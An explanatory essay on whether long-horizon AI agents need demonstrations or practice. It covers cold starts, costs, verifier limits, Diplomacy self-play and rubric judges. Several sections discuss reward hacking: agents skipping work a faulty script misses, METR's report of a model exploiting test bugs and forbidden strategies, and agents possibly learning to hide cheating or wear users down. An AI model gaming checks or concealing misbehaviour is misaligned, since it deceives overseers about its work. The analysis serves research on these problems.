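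Repairing the simulator may have mattered more than any of this. Before the researchers stabilised the server, similar training runs got stuck near 47% because the simulated apps silently became corrupted. Afterwards, comparable runs reached 73% to 74%. Someone who saw only the early runs might have concluded that practice alone could not get past 47% and that the agent needed demonstrations.

### Why these agents could do without

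The untrained Qwen3-14B completed 22.8% of the normal test's errands within 50 turns. If it had the same chance of success on every training errand, practically every group of 32 attempts would contain both successes and failures. In the actual training run, groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about ten rounds. CANOPY is therefore good evidence that an agent can go from occasional to frequent success without demonstrations. It is weak evidence about the migration, where the agent succeeds once in 87 attempts, and no evidence about the 100-decision project.

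Neither group added demonstrations of errands, but both started from Qwen models that Alibaba had already trained to hold conversations and follow instructions, and that training uses examples of good answers.

The gain was about a third as large on software repair as on AppWorld. Pu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 5,639 bugs from 1,667 public projects, with 16 attempts per bug, and left out every project that appears in the test. The agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 31.3% to 47.9%, and to 50.2% with a larger allowance in the test. They changed several settings between the two experiments, so task difficulty is only one possible reason for the smaller gain.

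Their comparison of published results also includes a nearly opposite experiment. A method called ESAT starts from the same Qwen3-14B and trains it to imitate a teacher model on invented errands with simulated app replies, so the model never practises in AppWorld. It scored 75.2% on the normal test and 58.5% on the harder one, averaged over eight runs. CANOPY's averages are 8 points higher on both tests. The gap is approximate because the groups put different software around the model, but imitation alone evidently achieved most of CANOPY's score.

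### When skipping the cold start went wrong

Pu and colleagues cite one AppWorld paper as evidence against their own view. In that paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025) at Amazon used a method called SAGE to train an agent to save useful pieces of code while it works. For example, it might write a function that finds the user's password and logs in to the music app, then call that function in the next errand. Training rewards the agent for completing errands, with a bonus when a saved function helps with a later one.

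Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was bad at this way of working. It completed 30.7% of the normal test with the library and 39.2% without it. Wang and colleagues therefore had Claude 3.5 Sonnet do the training errands, kept 1,129 successful examples, and trained the model to imitate them before reinforcement learning. They then compared this with other ways to start:

| Start of training | Score after reinforcement learning | Tokens written per errand |
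|---|---|---|
| The released model, unchanged | 40.7 | 2,532 |
| Imitation of the model's own attempts | 66.5 | 2,321 |
| A warm-up by reinforcement learning | 68.3 | 2,556 |
| Imitation of Claude | 72.0 | 1,475 |

Without any preparation, the agent scored 40.7%, which is the collapse Pu and colleagues refer to. But most of the difference disappeared once the agent learned the new format from its own attempts. Claude's examples added about four points over the better of the two alternatives and made the agent much more concise.

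Wang and colleagues also trained the same model without a library or demonstrations, using a variant of R1-Zero's method. It scored 69.2% on single errands, less than three points below SAGE. So the saved functions needed the cold start to work, but the model could learn the errands almost as well without it. SAGE's advantage was clearer on complete scenarios, where the agent has to get all three variations right. SAGE scored 60.7% on these, and the model trained without demonstrations scored 51.8%.

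Claude, which provided the demonstrations, completed 57.1% of the normal test, and the model trained only to imitate it completed 55.2%. Reinforcement learning then raised that model's score well above Claude's. A demonstrator doesn't have to be better than the agent its developers want, but it has to succeed often enough to supply some examples.

Work on search agents, which look up answers on the web or in documents, mostly fits the same pattern. *Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) compares training with and without a cold start and finds similar final scores. Without one, however, the agent sometimes collapsed partway through training and began to write garbled commands that no program could run, which never happened after a cold start. In *When Every Rollout Fails* (2026), a cold start to get Qwen3-8B used to the format of the agent software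 produced small gains before the main training began, from 8.6% to 11.2% on SWE-bench Verified and from 12.7% to 16.4% on BrowseComp-Plus. The newer Qwen3.5-9B started without one. Perhaps its developers had already taught it such formats, in which case the demonstrations moved to an earlier stage that outsiders can't see.

*Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, finds that about half of the papers in its tables skip the cold start for simplicity. The rest report that it makes learning steadier and faster, again largely because the agent masters the format early. The survey does describe one case that looks like the exploration problem. When a web agent called WebSailor was trained on complicated questions, early successes were extremely rare, and the version with a cold start ended up far better than the version without. *WebSailor* (2025) reports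 that the demonstrations taught the agent to use its tools and to follow an outline through long reasoning.

A cold start can therefore solve two different problems. If the agent only lacks the format, a few hundred short examples are enough, and it hardly matters who produces them. If it has no successes to learn from, the examples have to show how to complete the task, so examples for a long project have to be long.

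### KLong

The trial with the longest tasks is *KLong*, in which Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter agent to reproduce machine-learning research. Their target benchmark was PaperBench, where the agent reads a published paper and rebuilds its code and experiments without access to the original code. A judge model then scores the result against detailed criteria that the paper's authors wrote.

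Training needs many more papers than the 20 in the test, so Liu and colleagues used agents to prepare them. One agent collected papers from the three main machine-learning conferences, and another read each paper and its official code and wrote the criteria. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then attempted the reproductions, and the researchers kept thousands of its better attempts. A single attempt is too long for the model to process at once, so they cut each one into overlapping pieces. They began every piece with the part where Claude reads the paper, so that the model has the information about the project even when it practises a late step.

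After the cold start, Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning. A full reproduction can take more than 12 hours, which they considered too long to run in full during training, so they stopped attempts at a time limit and had the judge score the work done so far. They raised the limit from two hours to four and then six. The table shows the average score at each stage.

| Stage | PaperBench score | Turns per attempt | Hours per attempt |
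|---|---|---|---|
| After general supervised training | 38.6 | 115 | 1.5 |
| After imitating Claude's attempts | 55.9 | 733 | 8.9 |
| After practice with a two-hour limit | 57.3 | | |
| After practice with a four-hour limit | 58.7 | | |
| After practice with a six-hour limit | 62.6 | | |

Training on Claude's attempts as demonstrations added 17 points, and practice then added 7. This is the best evidence so far that demonstrations matter more as tasks get longer. But practice came after the demonstrations, so the table doesn't show what it would have achieved without them. The comparison is also uneven, because the demonstrations covered whole reproductions and practice covered at most the first six hours.

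Some of the 17 points in the first jump may come simply from the agent learning to keep working. It stopped after an hour and a half before the cold start and worked for almost nine hours afterwards. Reinforcement learning could perhaps also teach agents to keep working, if longer attempts reliably earned higher rewards.

Practice with rising time limits is a version of the curriculum that the optimists on LessWrong had in mind. Its main obstacle is the need to judge unfinished work, and Liu and colleagues got around it. After two hours, an attempt at a paper already meets some of the criteria on the list, whereas the discarded code from the migration would meet none.

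The agent scored below its teacher, Claude, which scored 69.8 on the same papers. Its long practice also hardly helped it on other tasks. It solved 314 of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, while the version that had only imitated Claude solved 304. On 48 hard tasks in a command-line test, it solved 8 and the other version solved 7. Both differences are small enough that they could be luck.

### From hours to weeks

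An AppWorld attempt in CANOPY's training took 42 turns on average, while the engineer took 9,600 actions in her month of work. KLong's 733 turns are closer, at about a thirteenth of her total. The gap is larger in tokens. CANOPY's agent read or wrote about 11,000 tokens per attempt, while an attempt at the migration might take 110 million, 10,000 times as many, by the rough estimate used for its cost. All of CANOPY's training, including generation and updates, processed 3.5 billion tokens, about as many as 32 attempts at the migration would.

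Developers therefore can't just run CANOPY on month-long projects. At $1,100 an attempt, 259,200 attempts would cost $285 million. If each round of attempts took 13 days, 90 rounds would take more than three years, however many machines the developers had. Recording one engineer on each of 90 projects would cost about $1.4 million at the earlier price of $16,000 a project.

The comparison makes the recordings look more useful than they are, because imitation alone wouldn't produce a reliable agent, and a developer able to train an agent through practice would use far fewer attempts. Still, CANOPY gets its results by making many attempts, 2,880 at each task. Pu and colleagues say that "minimalist" refers to how few components their method has, not to how much computing it uses. They also limit their claim to agents that work through code, over tens of turns, with a program to check the result.

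### Who gave the demonstrations

In nearly all of these trials, a language model supplied the demonstrations. KLong and SAGE used versions of Claude. *Temp-R1* (2026), which trains an agent to answer questions about the order and dates of events, used GPT-4o. *WebExplorer* (2025) used a commercial model to show its agent how to search and browse. *When Every Rollout Fails* used a larger Qwen model. All five kept only the attempts that passed a check. People could have recorded such tasks fairly cheaply, since someone could probably do all of AppWorld's training errands in a few days. But a model was cheaper still and produced examples in the right format.

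Developers who publish their recipes also describe using demonstrations generated largely by models. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes training Qwen3-8B on synthetic examples first and then with reinforcement learning. The Kuaishou team says it published the full recipe because the makers of powerful agents leave out critical details about their training. Moonshot AI's 2025 report on its open model Kimi K2 describes simulating users and tools, then using another model to pick out the good conversations for supervised training. DeepSeek took most of its demonstrations for R1 from R1-Zero.

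So the trials that found a cold start useful, or even necessary, show that a weaker agent benefits from a stronger one's attempts, not that agents need recordings of people. Anthropic hasn't published whether anyone recorded long projects to train Claude, so KLong may have learned indirectly from human recordings through Claude, or only from what Claude learned by practising.

The supply of model-made demonstrations is also limited by what the strongest model can do. Liu and colleagues could get thousands of day-long examples because Claude could already do the work fairly well. If a model succeeds at the migration once in 87 attempts, one successful example costs about $96,000, while a person costs $16,000. At these prices, the model becomes cheaper than a person once it succeeds more than about 7% of the time. Human recordings would then be worth buying only for projects that the best available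 model almost never finishes, and those projects would get longer or stranger as models improve.

### What companies pay for

OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, used a web browser by looking at the screen and clicking. According to its system card, OpenAI trained it with both supervised learning and reinforcement learning. Supervised learning, which included human demonstrations of computer tasks, taught the model to read a screen and click in the right place. Reinforcement learning taught it to reason, correct its errors and handle unexpected events. OpenAI therefore relied on reinforcement learning, rather than human recordings, to teach the judgement that a long project requires.

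Companies also buy a lot of expert work other than recordings. Mercor (2026) reports that training on fewer than 1,000 expert-labelled tasks nearly doubled an open model's score on Mercor's own test of professional work. A model trained on about 2,000 tasks ranked first in corporate law and fourth overall. Mercor sells this kind of expert work to AI developers, so its results need independent confirmation. The training it describes is reinforcement learning, in which the experts supply the tasks and the agent makes the attempts itself.

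Dwarkesh Patel sees this kind of spending as evidence that models can't yet learn on the job as people do. In a December 2025 essay, he pointed out that AI companies pay to train models in particular skills, such as using a browser or building a financial model in a spreadsheet. People don't have to rehearse every program they might use before they start a job, because they learn as they go. He argued that if models were about to learn this way, the training would soon be pointless. Companies' continued spending on it suggests they don't expect this to happen soon.

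CANOPY's figures support his premise, since its agent needed 2,880 tries at the same task, far more than an employer would allow a new assistant. His conclusion is less secure, because a company might pay to prepare even a model that learns well. Millions of customers use the same spreadsheet program, and it is cheaper to teach the model once than to have it learn the program again in every office. His argument also applies to practice as much as to demonstrations. If he is right that agents learn poorly from both, that doesn't make recordings of people a better remedy than more practice tasks.

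In April 2026, Meta went beyond buying examples and began recording its own employees' keystrokes and screens to train its models. The memo about the programme named menus and shortcuts as things for the models to learn, but not how to run projects. Operator learned the same kind of skill through supervised learning.

Even so, a programme like this would capture long projects by accident. The $16,000 price of a recording is the engineer's wages, so if her employer is already paying her to migrate the database, recording her work costs little more than the software and storage. After half a year, a large company would have recordings of thousands of month-long stretches of work, including failed projects, which nobody would pay an expert to demonstrate.

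Recordings of long projects would be hard to train on. An engineer working on a month-long migration also answers emails about other projects, so someone would have to work out which of her keystrokes belong to the migration. Half of the relevant conversation may happen on a colleague's screen or in a corridor, and keystrokes don't show her reasons. A log also doesn't include the saved databases that an agent would need to start practising from the middle of the migration.

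## Which parts of a long project can no automatic reward check?

The estimates so far assume that a program can check, at the end of four weeks, whether the migration succeeded. A program can check some parts of the engineer's project, but others need a person's judgement, and the results of a few aren't known for months.

| Part of the migration | Who or what can judge it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Every invoice matches the old one to the cent | A program | The same day |
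| The known programs run on the new database | A program | The same day |
| The way back to the old database works | A program, on a test machine | The same day |
| The finance report still shows what the department needs | The finance staff | When they next read it |
| Moving the switch date was the right decision | The engineer's manager and the finance staff | That week |
| Another engineer can understand the new layout | An experienced colleague | After some hours of reading |
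| The year-end accounts come out right | The accountants | Up to a year later |
| Later engineers can change the system without breaking it | Those engineers | Months or years later |

Developers can automate some of the later checks. If they know the accountants close the books in December, they can set the test machine's clock to December 31 and run the year-end accounts on day 20. But someone has to think of the check first, and the engineer didn't think of the twelfth program.

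Human judgement is expensive at the scale of reinforcement learning. Suppose a colleague spends one day reviewing each of the 3,200 attempts it might take to teach an agent the migration. At $100 an hour, the reviews add about $2.6 million to the $3.5 million for the attempts and take one person about 13 years. Slow verdicts also delay training. If the agent needs ten rounds of practice and each verdict arrives after six months, training takes five years.

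### Do longer tasks have vaguer goals?

Agents fail more often at long tasks, possibly because long tasks are less well defined. A one-minute programming task might be a single function with one right answer. An eight-hour task usually requires some taste in design, and a month-long one often means satisfying other people and writing code they can maintain.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports that models did worse on "messier" tasks and that longer tasks tended to be messier, although METR's researchers decided what counted as messy. METR also notes that realistic tasks rarely come with automatic scoring and often involve other agents, limited resources and changing surroundings.

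But vague goals can't fully explain why agents fail more often on longer tasks, because this also happens on METR's long tasks, which are all scored automatically. Long tasks also give an agent more chances to make mistakes, may need more specialist knowledge, and are harder to complete if the agent persists with a failing approach. And some long projects have exact goals. When Sumner ported Bun, the old program defined what the new one should do.

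Short tasks can have vague goals too. METR (2026) studied 296 code changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's automatic tests. Four maintainers, people who decide which changes three open-source projects accept, reviewed them without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some changes were badly written or ignored the project's standards, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem. The original human solutions to these tasks changed only about 17 lines on average.

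METR estimated the inconsistency by giving the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68%, but on average they rated the changes as 90% of the way to acceptable, so they disagreed mostly about finishing touches. The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may fail a different but valid solution. METR found this in only 1 of the 27 problems it checked, so in its sample the tests were mostly too lenient.

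Long projects have more parts that a test can't score, and people need longer to review those parts, although length itself doesn't make a goal vague.

### When the reward stands in for the goal

Suppose developers reward the agent whenever the engineer's comparison script finds no differences, and the script still skips the hardest table. In a round of eight attempts, one copies all the data correctly, two copy everything except that table, and five try to copy every table but get some amounts wrong. The three that pass each count +0.625, and the five that fail each count −0.375. Two-thirds of the positive reinforcement goes to attempts that left out the hard table, so more attempts will leave it out in the next round. Leaving it out is also easier than copying it, so the shortcut may eventually replace the correct solution.

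Researchers call this reward hacking. *RubricArmor* (2026) defines it as a case where raising an imperfect reward lowers the true objective. It cites a 2023 experiment in which training against a learned reward model, past a certain point, reduced the score from a better judge.

A verifier's random errors are less harmful than its consistent ones. If a reviewer rejects a third of good migrations at random, the agent needs more attempts, but the errors average out. A script that always skips the same table, however, trains the agent in every round to ignore that table.

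An imperfect verifier also makes it hard to measure what an agent can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had with any other public model on its standard agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. The estimated 50% time horizon depended on what METR did with those attempts:

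| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

Under METR's usual rule, the model's horizon was about a day and a half of work. Counting cheating as success raised it to well over a working month. The second figure is about 24 times the first, a gap of 4.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. METR considers none of the figures robust. Based on other test results and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, but METR says this did not change its conclusions.

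Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. If a scorer like this provided the reward in training, every undetected case would teach the agent to cheat again. Developers can penalise the cases they detect, but an agent may then learn to hide its cheating. METR has a similar concern that if future models appear to misbehave less often, they may have learned to avoid detection.

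### Conventions that practice does not find

An exact verifier can still leave out something people care about. In the board game Diplomacy, the rules determine who wins, but a player also has to work with others who have their own habits.

Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. All players write their orders at the same time. In the version that researchers use, they can't talk, so they cooperate only through their moves. If a game ends in a draw, a player with $C_i$ centres scores

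$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}.$$

Three survivors with 16, 10 and 8 centres would score 61%, 24% and 15%. Seven equally good players average 14.3% each.

Two players often have to cooperate to capture a defended place. One attacks, and the other orders a unit to support that exact attack. Either player could take either role, but if both expect to support, neither attacks. Any consistent habit for choosing roles works as long as everyone shares it.

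Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA through self-play with no human games. In a two-player version, DORA beat top human players, averaging 78% over 26 games after a correction for luck. In the seven-player game, they placed one agent among six copies of another. SearchBot, one of the agents they used for comparison, had learned from human games:

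| Single agent | Score among six SearchBots | Score among six DORAs |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | 11.0% | 3.2% and 7.5%, between two separately trained DORAs |
| SearchBot | | 1.1% |
| An agent that began with human games and then used self-play | 36.3% | 3.2% |

Two DORAs from separate training runs could not cooperate well even with each other. The researchers suggest that self-play can settle on any of many sets of habits, some very different from people's. DORA scored 22.8% among six copies of DipNet, a weaker agent trained on more than 150,000 human games (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019, *No Press Diplomacy*). The agent that began with human games scored 45.6% in the same test.

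A year later, the group tested agents against people. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first cloned human play, then used self-play with a penalty for moving away from the clone. Each player in the simulated games maximises

$$u-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau),$$

where $u$ is its expected score, $\pi$ gives its probabilities for each move, $\tau$ gives the clone's, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the difference between them. If the agent always plays a move that the clone would choose 1% of the time, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is about 4.6. With $\lambda=0.1$, the penalty is 0.46, almost half the value of winning the whole game. With $\lambda=0.0001$ it hardly matters. The training mixed several values of $\lambda$, to simulate players who follow convention to different degrees. When the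 agent itself played, it used a low value so that it could take advantage of good moves.

The resulting agent, Diplodocus, came in two versions. The researchers entered both in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants. Each game had one agent and six people, who knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. Each agent played 50 games. The ranking covers the 43 participants, human and machine, who played at least five:

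| Agent | Use of human games in training | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Stronger penalty for leaving human play | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Weaker penalty on average | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Practice against imitations of people | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

The margins of error are about 3 or 4 percentage points, so the tournament doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people or than BRBot. DORA, which used no human data, ranked below 31 of the 43 participants. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each chose one of the Diplodocus versions as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

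The human data helped most when training kept using it. An agent that started from cloned human play, then trained without the penalty, gradually stopped playing like a person. Starting with supervised training may therefore not be enough for conventions, because later practice can erase them.

Language models start with far more knowledge of human conventions than DORA did, because pretraining includes people's writing. But they can drift from them, as R1-Zero did when it mixed English and Chinese. Pretraining also can't include habits that exist only inside one company. For example, the engineer's finance department may expect a week's notice before any change. The agent could learn this by asking, by reading old messages or from a complaint, but not by practising with copies of itself.

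### Rubrics and model judges

Many of the judgements that a simple test can't make can be written as a rubric, which a language model then applies. The usual reward is

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $s_k$ is 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an agent that meets the first and last criteria earns 0.7.

Models can apply clear criteria well. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) report that three leading models agreed with medical and scientific experts about as well as experts agree with one another. The researchers used these models as a panel to check what happens when a judge provides the reward in training.

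Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. Every 25 updates, they counted how many of the judge's newly accepted criteria the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge improved until update 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

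The judges made a few common types of mistake. Often a criterion required two things and the judge accepted an answer with only one. For the migration, a criterion might be "The agent rehearsed going back and recorded how long it took," and a careless judge would accept a report that mentions only the rehearsal. The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but about a seventh as many.

But a better judge could not fix the rubric itself. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those from the untrained model. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it did not. The trained model's answers were more complete, but longer, less accurate and less relevant.

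A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6% to checking correctness or penalising unwanted content. Listing all the ways an answer can go wrong is much harder than listing the facts it should include. A migration rubric would have the same problem. If it asked for documentation, a rollback plan and a full set of tests, an agent could produce hundreds of pages of them that no colleague would want to maintain.

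These results come from written answers and a single training run per setting. The panel is also made up of models, which may share the judges' blind spots. Researchers have begun to work on fixes. *RubricArmor* corrects faults in the rubric before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria during training, so the agent can't keep optimising for the same list. It also compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge on unfamiliar questions, and treats a large gap as a sign of reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants known biases in a judge so that researchers can see when a model starts to exploit them.

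None of these methods adds a criterion that nobody has thought of. KLong's judge had detailed criteria for each paper, but those criteria relied on the paper's official code. A new migration has no finished version to derive criteria from.

### Corrections from the people who use agents

People who use agents find faults that no rubric lists, and they often point them out at once. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, users pushed back against the agent's work in nearly half of turns, while the agents asked for clarification in only about 3%. Users of deployed agents therefore already provide many judgements about particular steps, at no extra cost to the developers.

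One way to use a correction is to turn it into a rule, without changing the model's parameters. In *TellOnce* (2026), a program handles each correction as follows:

1. It checks whether the user's message contains a requirement that could apply again, and reads the recent conversation to work out what the user meant.
2. It decides whether the rule applies everywhere or only in one project.
3. It compares the rule with existing ones, and then adds, revises or replaces a rule. It deletes one only if the user explicitly withdraws it.
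4. Where possible, it writes a check that blocks a forbidden action or asks the agent to revise its work.

If the finance department complains about a change made in the last week of the month, the program could block changes in that week from then on. This would teach the convention after one mistake, whereas reinforcement learning might need many.

Corrections also seem to add something that a record of the work lacks. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) tests an agent that turns its experience into reusable skills as it works through SWE-bench Verified. One version learns only from records of its own execution, and the other also learns from user feedback. Feedback improved the quality and efficiency of the work. But the records came from an agent, so the comparison doesn't show how much a recording of a skilled person would teach.

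Developers could also reward an agent for receiving fewer corrections from the user. *SWE-Together* (2026) replays coding sessions with a simulated user, scores the final code, including on requirements the user added along the way, and counts how often the user corrected the agent. Two agents can finish with equally good code after very different numbers of corrections. But an agent trained on this reward could learn to hide problems or wear the user down. Developers would also need to make sure that the simulated user complains about the same things as a real one.

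Users correct only the mistakes they notice. Nobody in the company could have complained about the missing program before day 16, or will complain about the year-end accounts until December. Corrections also come mostly from work that people already trust agents to do, and for now that work rarely lasts a month.

### Would recordings do better?

A recording of the engineer shows norms that nobody has to write down. For example, she asks how much the finance report matters before she moves the date, and she rehearses the rollback before she needs it. Recordings may also help an agent avoid mistakes that a rubric can't list, because competent engineers don't make most of them. No recording would show an engineer writing hundreds of pages of documentation for one migration, so an agent that stays close to the recordings is unlikely to do it.

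But the recording doesn't mark which of her choices were good, so the two days of patching remain a problem. Copying also tends to produce ordinary work or worse. Bakhtin and colleagues note that clones play worse than the people they imitate in chess, Go and Diplomacy. In their games between agents, an agent trained only to imitate people averaged 6%, while the two Diplodocus versions averaged 28% and 29%. Even accepted work isn't a clear standard, since METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human changes their projects had merged.

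Diplodocus suggests using recordings as a restraint on reinforcement learning rather than as the target. Suppose a clone of recorded engineers would leave out the hard table 1% of the time. If the restraint has strength $\lambda=0.1$, an agent that always leaves the table out incurs a penalty of 0.46 but still earns a reward of 1 from the faulty script. An honest attempt succeeds only about once in 87 tries, so cheating still earns far more on average. The penalty exceeds the reward only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.22. At that strength, the penalty would equally discourage a better method that engineers rarely use.

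A model can learn most workplace conventions without recordings of whole projects. Writing a message to the finance department takes a few minutes, and companies already have old messages, review comments and tickets that show how their employees treat one another. Recordings of several weeks of work would also show norms about time, such as how long to keep patching before changing the plan.

Another advantage of old projects is that their consequences are already known. If a company had recorded a migration two years ago, it could now check which parts later needed repair and whether the year-end accounts were correct. An agent practising today would have to wait for those results. However, hardly any such recordings exist, and Meta began recording its employees only in April 2026, so the consequences of that work have had only a few months to appear. A repair two years later also doesn't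 show which of 9,600 actions made it necessary.
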